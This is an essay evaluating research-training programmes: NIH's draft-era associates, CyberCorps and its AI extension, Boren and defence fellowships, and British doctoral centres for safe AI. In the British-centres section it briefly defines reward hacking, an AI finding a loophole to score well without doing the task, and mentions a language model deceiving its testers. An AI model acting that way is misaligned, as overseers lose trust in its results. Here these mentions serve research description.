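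Before they applied, attendees had published an average of 1.0 articles, against 0.6 for the others, and 14% had gone to Harvard Medical School, against 7.5%. To correct for these differences, the economists estimated each man's chance of admission from his medical school, publications, honours, intended hospital and other recorded traits. They then gave more weight to men whose outcome had been unlikely. If two finalists each had an 80% chance and NIH admitted only one, the admitted man would count as 1.25 people (1 divided by 0.8) and the other as five (1 divided by 0.2). After weighting, the two groups had similar recorded traits.

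| Outcome | Attendees | Other finalists | Difference after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job in research | 69% | 46% | 17 percentage points |
| Last job in research | 52% | 30% | 19 percentage points |
| Articles after training | 77.8 | 37.3 | 63% more |
| Money from R01 grants (2015 dollars) | $3.1 million | $1.2 million | 66% more |
| Patents | 1.7 | 0.7 | 63% more |
| Own trainees who later won R01 grants | 0.76 | 0.21 | 61% more |

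The program had large effects on careers that lasted for decades. It raised the chance that a physician chose research from 46% to 63%, an increase of about a third. The abstract overstates this result by calling attendees "twice as likely" to choose research, because only the odds doubled. Attendees were also more likely to reach the top of their profession. Seven won Nobel Prizes, and none of the other finalists did.

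The averages also hide how uneven the output was. The median attendee published 34 articles after training and the median non-attendee five. Many of the men who published no articles were treating patients. In the 2019 version of their paper, Azoulay and colleagues looked only at men who had started out in research jobs and found that attendees published 31% more. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, since the programme influenced who took a research job, but it suggests that much of the gain came from turning doctors into researchers.

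### Measuring research style

The paper's main claim about research direction is that attendees acquired a "translational" style, linking laboratory research with the clinic. Joseph Goldstein and Michael Brown are the best-known example. As associates, they saw patients at the Clinical Center with an inherited form of very high cholesterol. In the laboratory, they traced the disease to a lack of the receptors that remove cholesterol from the blood. Their discovery informed the development of statins and won them a Nobel Prize in 1985.

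To measure style across thousands of careers, Azoulay and colleagues used the subject headings, about ten per article, that the National Library of Medicine attaches to articles. They looked for headings that named a disease and headings that indicated laboratory work, such as a molecular technique, a cell structure or a laboratory animal. A paper on a yeast enzyme would count as basic science, one on the same enzyme in liver disease as translational, and a report on the symptoms of 50 liver patients as "other clinical". Clinical trials formed a fourth group. The four groups covered 93% of the men's articles.

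The next table covers the 2,584 men who published anything after their training and excludes articles they wrote as trainees. The last column shows how many more articles attendees published than the other finalists, after weighting.

| Type of article | Disease heading | Laboratory heading | Extra articles by attendees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | No | Yes | 115% |
| Translational | Yes | Yes | 53% |
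| Clinical trial | Either | Either | 54% |
| Other clinical | Yes | No | 15% (could be chance) |
| All articles | | | 48% |

The programme clearly changed what these doctors worked on. Basic science articles more than doubled while ordinary clinical articles hardly grew, whereas a general rise in productivity would have increased all four types by about the same amount. The difference began during training, when attendees published about 2.6 times as many basic science articles as the others, and persisted through careers that averaged about 38 years.

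The evidence for a specifically translational style is weaker. Attendees published 53% more translational articles but also 48% more articles overall, so translational work made up almost the same share of their output as of the other finalists' output. The share of basic science was about 45% higher among attendees. The 2019 version of the paper estimated shares directly, using a narrower definition of laboratory work, with similar results. The translational share was 10% higher among attendees, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of articles using laboratory animals and other model organisms was 49% higher, and the share about any disease was 9% lower.

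Other measures fit the paper's claim better. Clinical trials that cited translational research made up a 29% larger share of attendees' articles, which suggests that attendees paid more attention to laboratory findings when they tested treatments. Attendees also published more in six journals that advertise a translational focus, though the 2019 version concedes that many physician-scientists would call these basic science journals.

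The method may also miss some links between laboratory and clinic because it classifies each article separately. A doctor who published a study of mouse cells one year and a trial in patients the next would have connected the two without writing a translational article. Many attendees may have done this, since they did not give up clinical writing to work in the laboratory. The safest conclusion is that NIH turned many doctors into laboratory scientists and gave others a clinical practice informed by laboratory research, in proportions that can't be determined from the headings.

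Azoulay and colleagues go further and say that the style became a model for training physician-scientists throughout the country. Former associates were in a position to spread it. An earlier study by Khot and colleagues found that former associates were three times as likely as other medical school professors to become deans, and the number of medical school professors more than doubled between 1975 and 2005. But nobody has measured the research style of the people the associates trained.

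### Could the interviewers have picked future scientists?

Weighting can correct only for recorded traits, so a selection effect may remain if the interviewers noticed anything else. Attendees had applied to an average of 3.9 NIH institutes and other applicants to 2.9, which may mean that attendees were more interested in research from the start. The economists included this number in their estimates, but the index cards did not record other signs of interest.

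Azoulay and colleagues reply that interviews of this kind are poor at spotting talent. In 1979 the Texas legislature forced a medical school in Houston to take 50 students it had rejected after interviews, and they did about as well as their classmates. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on cancer genes, believed he got his place in the programme partly because he had studied literature. His interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. The programme's effect on publications was also at least as large among men who had published nothing before they applied, for whom the interviewers had little evidence to judge.

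The economists also calculated that, to explain away the results, hidden differences would have to be 1.5 to 2.3 times as closely tied to selection as the recorded traits, depending on the outcome. They consider this reassuring, but it is less so if a wish to become a scientist matters much more than a man's medical school or honours, as it plausibly does.

Their argument about style has a similar gap. They say it "strains credulity" that interviewers could have detected an aptitude for translational research in particular. But interviewers only had to notice who liked laboratory work, and the biggest difference between the groups was in basic science. Selection probably explains some of the change in direction, though interviewers would have had to be remarkably accurate for it to explain a doubling.

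The draft lotteries of 1969 to 1971 assigned men numbers at random by birth date, but they did not give economists a better test of the program's effects. The test would have compared men whose numbers the government called with men whose numbers it never called, and it needed the first group to be more likely to join NIH. Physicians were already subject to their own draft, and the lottery did not predict who joined.

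Men who stayed three years published 106% more than non-attendees, and those who stayed two years published 49% more. The most committed associates, and those their supervisors rated highest, were probably the ones who stayed longer, so the extra year may not have caused the difference.

### An unusual pool of applicants

The war makes the study more convincing but harder to apply elsewhere. The draft pushed doctors with little interest in research to apply, so the programme could change more careers than a fellowship that attracts only committed researchers. The draft also brought many of the country's best young doctors to one campus, where they learned from one another.

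Only 78 of the 1,037 finalists from 1965 to 1969 did not join, so the comparison for those years is weak, and most of the evidence comes from 1970 to 1972. Among men who applied between 1973 and 1975, attendees were still 13.5 percentage points more likely to start in research, but their lead in publications shrank to about 15%, which could be due to chance. The authors suggest that good research training had become easier to find outside NIH. The quality of applicants may also have fallen as the draft ended.

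Many of the other finalists did research training at university hospitals, and only one man in the whole sample appears to have served in the Vietnam war zone. Attendees spent just six months longer in training overall than the other finalists. The study therefore mostly compares NIH's laboratories with other places to train, and its estimates may understate what research training does for a doctor who would otherwise get none.

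### Did anyone plan the direction?

The officials who ran the draft wanted doctors for the armed forces and had no view on research topics such as cholesterol receptors. NIH did not assign topics either. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who taught in the programme's early years, thought associates should work on problems of their own choice and not act as "servants" to their supervisors. Donald Fredrickson, who helped choose associates and later directed NIH, said the selectors wanted a variety of people because the laboratories had diverse interests.

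James Shannon, NIH's director from 1955 to 1968, organised the campus so that basic and clinical researchers would work closely together, and the Clinical Center had laboratories next to the wards on each floor. He believed that physicians trained in science could make discoveries about the body and apply them to patients. *Replenishing the physician-scientist pipeline in the post–late bloomer era* (Kelly, 2024) credits him with a series of programmes to train such physicians.

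The idea long predated Shannon. According to *The physician-scientist*, William Osler and six colleagues founded the Association of American Physicians in 1885 to advance "scientific and practical medicine", and the Flexner Report of 1910 urged medical schools to teach both science and clinical skills. Shannon had the money and buildings to put the idea into practice, and the draft supplied him with doctors.

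It is harder to say which part of the program changed the trainees. They may have learned laboratory skills, adopted their mentors' research tastes, made useful contacts or gained a prestigious credential. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that prestige alone could change what people study, which seems right, but they can't separate the effects of the other three. Research associates had little contact with patients, but relative to finalists for the same posts, they later published as much translational work as clinical associates did. Because the two groups often worked in the same laboratories, this suggests that the people around them mattered more than the duties NIH gave them.

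If so, the government passed its aims on to the trainees mainly through the scientists it had hired. Shannon could decide who worked in Bethesda and how close their laboratories were to the wards, but different mentors in the same buildings might have produced a different kind of researcher.

Shannon was also closely involved in the Medical Scientist Training Program, which NIH founded in 1964 to fund students taking joint medical and research degrees. It had supported more than 10,000 students by 2016, at a cost of over $100 million a year. Kelly calls it an enormous success. Azoulay and colleagues were less impressed in 2019, noting that leading doctors had continued for decades to warn that physician-scientists were disappearing. Those warnings don't measure the programme's effect, but it has less opportunity than the draft-era programme had to turn doctors who expected to treat patients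 into scientists, because its students choose both degrees at the outset.

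## Scholarships that require government service

NIH's payback rule counted almost any research or teaching job as service. Some other federal scholarships are stricter and require graduates to serve mainly in government jobs. The Boren awards recruit language specialists this way, and CyberCorps recruits cybersecurity staff. The Defense Department also runs a graduate fellowship that requires no service but limits students to fields the department has chosen. Comparing that fellowship with Boren and CyberCorps helps separate the effect of the service obligation from the effect of the money.

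| | Boren awards | CyberCorps | Defence graduate fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for | Language study abroad | Cybersecurity degrees, now with AI courses | Graduate study in 15 fields of science and engineering |
| Service owed | One year | As long as the scholarship lasted | None |
| Where service counts | Security agencies first, then other national security jobs, then education | Mostly federal executive agencies | Not applicable |
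| If the graduate finds no job | Repay the award or ask for a waiver | The scholarship becomes a loan | No penalty |

### The terms of the contract

CyberCorps, which NSF runs with the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, is a good example of how these contracts work. Under the 2026 call for applications, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, students receive tuition, fees and a stipend of $27,000 a year as undergraduates or $37,000 as graduate students, for up to three years. They also get $6,000 a year for costs such as conferences, books and professional training. In return, they must do summer internships in the field, agree to a background investigation, and work for the government after graduation for at least as long as they held the scholarship.

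The law also limits where graduates can serve. According to *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), GAO's audit of the programme, at least 70% of graduates must go to federal executive agencies. No more than 20% can go to Congress, to state, local and tribal governments, and to certain non-profits, and no more than 10% can teach cybersecurity at participating universities.

Graduates have 18 months to start an approved job and five years to finish their service, according to NSF's *2023 Biennial Report* (2024). NSF's rules (2023) require repayment for reasons that include poor grades, leaving the degree early and failing to complete the service. If a recipient doesn't repay, the scholarship becomes a federal student loan, with interest running from the date of the award. Partial service reduces the debt. For example, someone who received $120,000 for three years of study and served for one year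 would owe about $80,000 plus interest.

NSF can postpone the obligation for reasons such as further study, family leave or military duty, and it can cancel the debt in cases of death, permanent disability or extreme hardship. It rarely cancels the debt, and between 2014 and 2023 it released 12 students, six of whom were still studying.

The CyberCorps contract doesn't oblige any agency to hire the graduate. Agencies can appoint graduates without the usual open competition, but graduates owe the debt if no agency hires them.

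### Boren awards

Congress created the Boren awards through the National Security Education Act of 1991. They pay undergraduates and graduate students to learn languages abroad, usually for a full academic year. The Defense Language and National Security Education Office, which runs them for the Defense Department, received 853 applications and made 213 awards in 2025.

Students have a wide choice of subject. The office's list of preferred languages has more than 60 entries, so it restricts them hardly more than Title VI's list did. The preferred fields of study range from agriculture to law. In 2025, the 213 recipients chose 22 languages, and 99 of them went to East Asia and the Pacific.

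The service rule has become much stricter. At first, undergraduates owed no service, and graduate students could work in either government or education. Since 2008, recipients have had to look first for a job in the Departments of Defense, State or Homeland Security or in an intelligence agency. If they find none, they can take another job that supports national security, including one with a contractor. They can work in education only if they have clearly tried to find these other jobs, and the office decides case by case.

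By 30 September 2025, 6,130 recipients had reached their service deadline. Of these, 5,139 (83.8%) had completed or begun their service, 9.1% were in repayment and 3.8% had waivers. The office has sent about 3% of all recipients to forced collection. The next table shows the positions that recipients have filled in the priority agencies since 1994.

| Employer | Positions, 1994–2025 |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense, which the office now calls the Department of War | 1,729 |
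| Department of State | 1,665 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 639 |
| Intelligence agencies | 353 |

The completion rate is a poor measure of the awards' effect on careers, because recipients who refused to serve had to repay the money. A better measure is where recipients work once they are free to leave. Wolfanger, Russell and Miller (2014), in *Boren Scholarship and Fellowship Survey*, surveyed 2,012 former recipients who had finished their service, and 551 replied. Of those 551, 40% currently or most recently worked in the federal government and 20% in education.

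The 40% figure may not apply to all recipients. The survey left out everyone who had repaid the award or received a waiver, and only 16% of the graduate fellows replied, compared with 37% of the undergraduates. People in intelligence jobs may also have been reluctant to answer, which would make the federal share look too low. Wolfanger and colleagues had no comparison group and said they could draw no conclusions about cause.

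When asked what they would have done without the money, about 70% of former recipients said they would probably have studied their language anyway, but 53% thought they probably wouldn't have reached an advanced level. The same share said they would probably have worked for the federal government anyway, while 38% thought this unlikely. If these guesses are roughly right, the award changed how well people learned a language more often than which one they chose, and it led a substantial minority into government.

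Recipients' first jobs seem to have influenced their later careers. Of the 191 respondents whose first job after the award was in the federal government, 146 were also in the federal government in their current or most recent job. Of the 125 who started in education, 87 had stayed in education. People who wanted government careers presumably looked for government jobs first, so the service obligation can't be the only reason they stayed, but a rule that affects someone's first job may affect their career for many years.

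Tighter deadlines also put more pressure on recipients. In 2005 the time allowed to meet the service obligation fell from eight years to three for undergraduates and from five years to two for graduate students. Among respondents who won awards from 1994 to 2004, 34% said they took their service job partly to meet the deadline, and 12% said it was the only offer they had. Among later winners the figures were 48% and 22%. Federal hiring freezes probably contributed to the increases.

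### Objections to the link with security agencies

Associations of scholars who study Africa, Latin America and the Middle East opposed the Boren programme in the 1990s because the Defense Department ran it. They worried partly about keeping access to the countries they studied. A student learning Arabic in Jordan on a Boren award has promised to look for work in American defence or intelligence. People there might reasonably suspect the student of gathering information, and the suspicion could spread to American researchers unconnected with the programme. This objection would hold even if no student did anything wrong and job placement improved.

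Scholars also worried about independence, because a student who needs a security clearance after graduation may avoid a subject or a friendship that could complicate the background check. This is plausible but difficult to test, since an evaluator would need to compare the thesis topics of Boren fellows with those of students in the same departments on Title VI fellowships, which require no service. Some students saw no conflict between the two programs, as 85 of the 551 people in the survey had also held a Title VI fellowship.

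Former Pentagon officials, language experts and others who knew the programme well raised more practical doubts in interviews with Wolfanger and colleagues. Some said the focus on federal jobs was too narrow, because university staff and contractors also contribute to national security. Others said the office was supplying graduates without knowing how many the agencies needed, and that many agencies still preferred generalists to people with strong language skills. The RAND studies of Title VI had reported much the same problem more than 30 years earlier.

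David Boren, the senator who founded the programme, said its success would depend on the number of well-qualified people in key government agencies and in universities. By that standard, treating work in education as a last resort departed from the programme's original purpose. But Congress made the change openly, and it is reasonable for a government to ask for a year of work in return for funding a year abroad.

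### What CyberCorps can and cannot show

CyberCorps began with 31 students in 2001 and has produced more than 5,300 graduates, according to NSF's *SFS biennial reports*. By early 2022 NSF had spent about $621 million on 4,707 recipients, or roughly $132,000 each.

By October 2023, 94% of graduates had found approved jobs. Among those first employed since 2012, 83% found jobs within six months and 3% took longer than 18 months. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, had hired 762, more than any other employer. The Department of Energy had hired 434 and the Navy 396.

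GAO found that 64% of the 3,426 people placed by October 2021 had gone to executive agencies, below the 70% that the law now requires, and 24% had gone to national laboratories and other research centres that the government funds. GAO was still examining whether the law allowed graduates to serve in those centres. The 64% covers every year since 2001, so it doesn't show whether recent classes met the target.

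GAO checked 19 of the programme's legal requirements and found that NSF and OPM had fully met 13 and partly met six. OPM was supposed to collect proof of employment every year but did so only at the beginning and end of a graduate's service. NSF had no strategy for managing risks to the programme, so GAO drew up its own list of 14 risks and challenges.

The most important gap was in retention data. OPM surveyed graduates for up to eight years after their service, but between 2014 and 2019 only 32% to 50% replied, too few to calculate how long people stayed in government. Officials could have looked graduates up in the government's hiring records but had not done so because of data limitations.

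NSF has since tried to fill both gaps. From August 2023, graduates had to prove their employment every year of their service, according to MeriTalk SLG. NSF also published a survey of graduates who had finished their service between one and eight years earlier.

| Time in first job after graduation | Share of graduates |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 11.6% |
| 2 years | 23.5% |
| 3 years | 25.4% |
| 4 to 7 years | 8.2% |
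| Still in the same job | 31.3% |

Almost half left after two or three years, and very few left in the four years after that. Scholarships last up to three years, so many probably left when their service obligation ended. Some had finished their service too recently to have left later, which exaggerates the pattern. The survey also counted a move from the NSA to the Navy as a departure, although such a move doesn't reduce the government's cybersecurity staff. NSF gave no response rate for these figures, which come from the same annual surveys that GAO had found unreliable.

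### When the government stopped hiring

NSF held a workshop on placement problems in August 2003, when CyberCorps was two years old, according to NSF's *Federal Cyber Service*. The problems became much worse in 2025, when the Trump administration froze hiring and cut the federal workforce. From February, agencies including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew job offers to CyberCorps students, Defense One (2025) reported.

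The students still owed government service. Some had scholarships worth more than $100,000 that would turn into loans after 18 months, and many told CyberScoop that they regretted joining. The freeze also reached the NSA, the programme's largest employer. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office, senators quoted a notice on the intelligence agencies' careers website that the NSA had stopped hiring. The letter concerned a similar Defense Department scholarship, which cost over $100,000 a year for each student, and the senators warned that most of its graduates would go to private companies.

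During the government shutdown that autumn, an OPM spokesperson told CyberScoop that the agency would work with NSF on a "mass deferment" to give graduates more time. OPM also said it had not yet moved anyone into repayment, according to MeriTalk, and reminded graduates that state, local and tribal governments had qualifying jobs. But the law allows no more than 20% of graduates to serve outside the executive branch and universities, so most of a class could not have served in those governments without a change in the rules.

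A student who graduated in May 2025 would have reached the 18-month limit in November 2026 unless officials extended it. Even with an extension, that student would have spent more than a year looking for work while facing a possible six-figure debt. Few private-sector jobs would count toward the service requirement, though private companies may have had the most demand for the student's skills. The government had never promised to hire anyone, so it had not broken a contract.

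CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has urged the government to reduce this uncertainty and do more to keep the people it hires. Officials could also add a contract term that cancels the debt of any graduate who applied widely and received no offer, or who lost an offer because of a hiring freeze. This would cost little in normal years, when almost everyone finds a job.

### The extension to AI

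In 2026 NSF renamed the programme CyberAICorps and expanded it to cover both the use of AI in cybersecurity and the protection of AI systems. Universities can now choose between a cybersecurity track, which requires at least four cybersecurity courses and two in AI, and an AI track, where those minimums are reversed. MeriTalk reported that NSF made the first CyberAICorps awards in July, to 14 colleges and universities.

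These course requirements steer students more directly than the promise to work for the government does. A cybersecurity student who would have avoided machine learning must now take two AI courses to keep the scholarship. A university without such courses has a reason to create them, because it can receive up to $2.5 million over three years.

Protecting AI systems from attack is a narrow part of AI safety. The scheme would train people to stop attackers from stealing a model or corrupting its training data, but it wouldn't require them to learn how to check whether the model does what its users intend. The focus on security makes sense for a programme that needs to place its graduates, because government agencies employ many people to protect computer systems.

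CyberAICorps will probably have little direct effect on research. Of the CyberCorps students who graduated in 2022 and 2023, 52% earned master's degrees and 40% bachelor's degrees, while only 5% earned doctorates. Most will run or defend computer systems rather than set research agendas.

### Defence fellowships with no service owed

Congress authorised the National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate fellowships in 1989. They pay tuition and a stipend for three years at a university of the student's choice, and fellows have no obligation to the government afterwards. Applicants must propose to study one of 15 fields that the Defense Department considers important. Officials select about 10% of applicants, based on academic ability and the priority of the proposed field.

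Senator John McCain complained in 2016 that the department had spent $352 million on about 3,200 people, roughly $110,000 each, who had no further obligation to it. Partly in response, the department asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, to find out what the fellows had done.

The Department of Defense had kept no record of fellows after their awards. Belanich, DeMaio and colleagues therefore searched online for a random sample of 360 people who won fellowships between 2000 and 2009 (*Review of National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship*, 2019). They found enough information to classify the careers of 325, and 95% of those had worked in the field of their degree.

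Belanich and colleagues used a generous definition to reach the 95% figure, counting a fellow as working in the field after one job in it or after publishing research in it. They also left out the 35 people whose careers they could not trace. If none of those people had worked in their fields, the rate would be 85%.

A larger problem is the lack of a baseline. Fellows had chosen their subject before they applied. A physics student who won a fellowship and became a physicist counts as a success, even if they would have become a physicist on an ordinary research assistantship. The 15 fields include physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and the biosciences, so a scientist could do work far removed from defence and still count as a success.

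The closest comparison is with NSF's graduate fellows, who can study a wider range of subjects. Between 88.2% and 93.4% of them had jobs related to their graduate study. The difference is small, and the two evaluations collected data differently. NSF's fellows are also highly selected, so their outcomes can't show what an ordinary student would have done.

Rejected applicants would make a better baseline, since there are about nine for every fellow. If 90% of those who narrowly missed an award also worked in a designated field, the fellowship would have raised that share by only about five percentage points. The department would need to keep applicants' names and scores to make the comparison.

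About 25% of the fellows in the review had worked on defence, mostly as contractors or as researchers with defence grants. Only 7% worked directly for the federal government, including the Defense Department. The rate for NSF fellows with doctorates was 7.2%, though that includes people working for foreign governments. Naming priority fields doesn't seem to have brought many more people into government jobs.

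Belanich and colleagues argued that the programme was never meant to staff the department's laboratories, because universities and companies do much of the department's research. The department already had a scholarship for staffing its laboratories, SMART, which guarantees each recipient a job and requires service in return. SMART took more than 600 new students in 2025, according to the SMART Scholarship Program's *SMART Scholarship-for-Service Program Builds the DoD STEM Workforce* (2025).

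They also wrote that it was "not clear how the prioritization of those fields is determined", and suggested comparing fellows' subjects with the department's research needs year by year. The list was so broad that the department can't have shifted many students from one subject to another. It could steer research more strongly by funding narrower topics, with or without a service obligation.

### Where people work and what they study

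Service obligations probably affect where people work much more than what they study. About 64% of CyberCorps graduates went to executive agencies, whereas only 7% of the defence fellows became federal employees. Some of that gap is a selection effect, because students who dislike government work are unlikely to sign a contract that requires it. Cybersecurity graduates also have more government jobs open to them than most scientists do. But the number who left their first job after two or three years suggests that the contract kept some people in their jobs.

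What scholarship recipients study depends mainly on what the sponsor agrees to fund. Boren recipients owe government service but can choose from more than 60 languages, while CyberAICorps students must take particular courses. NSF could impose the same course requirements on students who owed no service.

A service obligation can still influence research indirectly, by sending people to an employer that decides which problems they work on. For a doctoral graduate who joins a government laboratory, that could matter more than the thesis topic. This works only while the government is hiring, and in 2025 the administration withdrew the jobs its scholars had promised to take, even though it wanted more cybersecurity and AI staff.

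## British doctoral centres for AI safety

Britain pays universities to train groups of students on a theme, whereas the American scholarships attach conditions to each student. To set up centres for doctoral training, a funder invites bids from universities and a panel picks the winners. Each winner recruits a new cohort of doctoral students every year and teaches them together while they write their own theses. A centre works much like a training grant, except that the professors who bid propose the theme.

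In 2023 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding body, awarded £117 million to 12 doctoral centres for AI. The announcement came on the eve of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, said the plans would "future proof our nation's skills base". She spoke of using AI safely and ethically but named no specific safety problem. Many of the centres apply AI in areas such as healthcare, agriculture and the environment.

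UKRI (2023) published summaries of the 32 outline bids that its panel had invited to the final stage that April. Six had titles promising safe, dependable, trustworthy or responsible AI. Four of these would have produced very different researchers:

- York wanted to keep AI safe in systems that change after people start using them, such as cancer screening.
- King's College London and Imperial College London wanted to build on AI that reasons with explicit rules.
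- Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh wanted to make robots dependable.
- Edinburgh also proposed a centre for responsible language technology, with Google, Meta and Amazon among its partners.

A panel that ranked these bids was therefore also choosing between kinds of safety research.

### Symbolic AI at King's and Imperial

The Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI CDT) took its first students in 2019. King's College London leads it, and Imperial's researchers announced in March of that year that they would take part, according to Imperial College London's *Safe & Trusted AI CDT* (2019).

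The centre's theme is symbolic AI, meaning systems that reason with explicit rules and models. For example, the program controlling a hospital robot might contain a logical formula stating that the robot must never enter a lift with a patient's bed in it, and another program could check every plan against that formula. A neural network trained on examples to do the same job would store what it had learned in a very large number of numerical settings, and nobody could identify one of them as the rule about lifts.

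The founders gave reasons that applied to AI in general. According to King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, self-driving vehicles and image recognition had shown that AI could be unsafe because nobody could give enough assurance about its behaviour. Systems often did not explain their decisions, and sometimes their engineers could not understand them. The founders proposed symbolic methods as the remedy because people can inspect an explicit model and sometimes prove things about it.

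The professors also already worked on the proposed remedy. STAI CDT's *PhD programme* lists the two universities' strengths, including logic and verification, automated planning, norms and computational argumentation, in which programs weigh arguments for and against a conclusion. A university strong in statistics might have proposed a centre for statistical testing to address the same problems.

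Students take technical courses in these methods and receive training in the philosophy and ethics of AI and in responsible research. They also do a group project and a hackathon with industrial partners, who helped design the training. The first cohort did its project with Royal Mail. Industry has committed more than £1 million to the centre. The centre's advisory board has nine members, mostly academics, and STAI CDT's *People* lists only one British government official among them, the head of information technology at the business department.

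The cohorts grew over time. The centre's website has profiles of 11 students from the first cohort. In 2022, 14 students started, and in 2023, 20 did, according to STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023) and its 2022 announcement.

### Whether students kept to the theme

The STAI CDT publishes short descriptions of its students' projects. The table sorts 45 projects by whether their descriptions mention symbolic or formal methods, robots, or large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Symbolic or formal methods here include argumentation, planning and knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. A project can count in more than one column.

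| Students who started | Descriptions | Symbolic or formal methods | Robots | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mostly 2022–23 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Later | 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

About a third of the students in every group mentioned the centre's theme, and that share did not change after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. The sample leaves out the 2020 cohort and some later students. The true share is probably higher, because many descriptions break off after a sentence or two. A broader definition would also raise it, since several students worked on causal models or game theory, which describe a system explicitly but are not usually considered symbolic AI.

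The next table sorts the students' publications, a larger sample, in the same way. It covers all 191 titles in STAI CDT's *Publications*, some of which are magazine articles or reports. Another reader might sort a few differently.

| Year | Titles | Symbolic or formal methods | Robots | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 27 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 50 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
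| 2024 | 44 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2025 | 39 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 2026 to date | 18 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Symbolic and formal methods appeared in just over half of the early titles and in 11% to 21% of those from each later year. Two students' papers exaggerate the fall. Patrick Henriksen, who worked on proofs about neural networks, wrote three of the seven early papers. Luke Thorburn co-wrote 28 of the 191, mostly about social media and the systems that recommend posts. Even without Thorburn's work, fewer than a quarter of the titles since 2022 named the centre's theme. The rest covered subjects such as bias, causal discovery, deception and machines that learn by imitation.

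The number of titles mentioning language models rose from zero in 2020–21 to seven of 39 in 2025. Only one title mentioned them in 2026, but that count is misleading because at least four others that year were about chatbots, AI-written code or teams of AI agents.

Theses are the best evidence of what students spent four years on, but few are finished. STAI CDT's *Theses* lists ten, and the centre's interviews with graduates add two. Seven of the 12 students started in 2019, four in 2020 and one in 2021. One title mentions combining neural networks with symbolic AI, one verification and one robots. None mentions language models, which is unsurprising because all 12 students had chosen their subjects before ChatGPT appeared.

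By any of these measures, less than half of the research fit the theme. The centre seems to have recruited people interested in safe AI and then let them work on many of the topics that phrase can cover.

### The 2019 theme after ChatGPT

King's and Imperial bid again in the 2023 round, five months after ChatGPT's release. They acknowledged that systems trained on data had advanced greatly, but argued that such systems were harder to explain and to check for safety. They said that because everyone was rushing towards these systems, the country also needed people who knew the alternative. The new centre would have taught both approaches and how to combine them in hybrid systems.

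This is a reasonable argument for diversity, because a government that trains everyone in the dominant method has nobody trained in the alternatives if that method reaches its limits. But most of the systems now causing concern are language models, and skill at building safe symbolic systems does little to make a language model safe. Combining the two kinds of system is the most promising answer, though the bid could not yet show that it worked at scale.

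The bid reached the final stage but seems to have failed. The centre has kept its old name. It lists Israel Mason-Williams, who started in October 2024, as an "aligned" student, a label for people attached to the centre but outside its funded cohorts. As of 2026, STAI CDT still describes its focus as symbolic AI.

Some students have carried out the hybrid idea anyway. Gabriel Freedman joins language models to formal structures of argument so that a person can see why the system accepted a claim and dispute it, according to his STAI CDT profile. Basak Kocaoglu is using mathematical logic to study reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing the task, according to STAI CDT. Omar Adalat uses logic to stop a learning system from taking unsafe actions. In April 2024 a supervisor advertised a studentship on new "formal techniques" for Constitutional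 AI, a way of training language models to follow written principles (Quercia 2024, *PhD studentships on Responsible AI at King's College London*).

Other students have moved away from the theme. Mason-Williams plans a thesis that uses mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to examine reasoning in language models, according to *Israel Mason Williams Curriculum Vitae*. Nathalie Kirch, another recent student, also works on mechanistic interpretability.

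The centre adapted slowly, mostly through its newest students. Its first cohort was in the fourth and last year of the programme when language models became the main concern of AI safety. Any doctoral scheme has this problem, but it is less severe when the theme is broad and loosely enforced. If the centre had required every thesis to use symbolic methods, Kirch and Mason-Williams would have had to study elsewhere.

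### Safety assurance at York

The University of York's centre, SAINTS, comes from a different tradition, safety engineering. Safety engineers have long had to persuade regulators that aircraft, railways and medical devices are safe enough to use, and they do so with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. York's bid applied this approach to autonomous systems that use AI.

York argued in its bid mainly that AI systems change after they go into use. A hospital might retrain its cancer screening software on new patients, or a driver might learn to trust a car more than it deserves, and evidence gathered beforehand would then be out of date. York proposed to train 60 researchers who could keep a system safe throughout its life. If the centre spreads them over five yearly cohorts, as King's and Imperial did, it will take about 12 a year.

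York, like King's, was working on its centre's theme before the government funded the centre. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity concerned with engineering safety, had funded York's work on assuring autonomous systems since 2018. The researchers had already published methods for building safety arguments about machine learning and autonomous machines, and had identified a need for more PhD graduates to extend that work. Ibrahim Habli, who led the older programme's research, became the centre's director. He said that methods for dealing with safety already existed, so "we don't need to reinvent the wheel". This is plausible for a delivery robot, but it is much less clear whether the same methods can cover a language model that might deceive its testers.

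The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* describes two research themes. One is the safety of AI over its lifetime, including testing, monitoring and retraining. The other is the safety of increasingly autonomous AI, including the handover of control between people and machines. Students come from computer science, law, philosophy, economics and sociology, and those who can't program well enough take a short course before they start. All students take classes on the technical, legal, ethical and social sides of the subject.

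The centre has more than 30 partners, including companies, regulators and charities. One is NATS, Britain's air traffic control company. Students spend part of the doctorate working with a partner, and some partners expect to offer them jobs. These partnerships will probably influence research more than the taught courses do, because partners also supply data and case studies. A student with access to air traffic data, for example, has a good reason to write a thesis on air traffic.

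York calls SAINTS the first British PhD programme wholly dedicated to AI safety, although King's and Imperial began their programme in safe and trusted AI five years earlier. York's claim presumably depends on treating "trusted" AI as a separate subject from AI safety.

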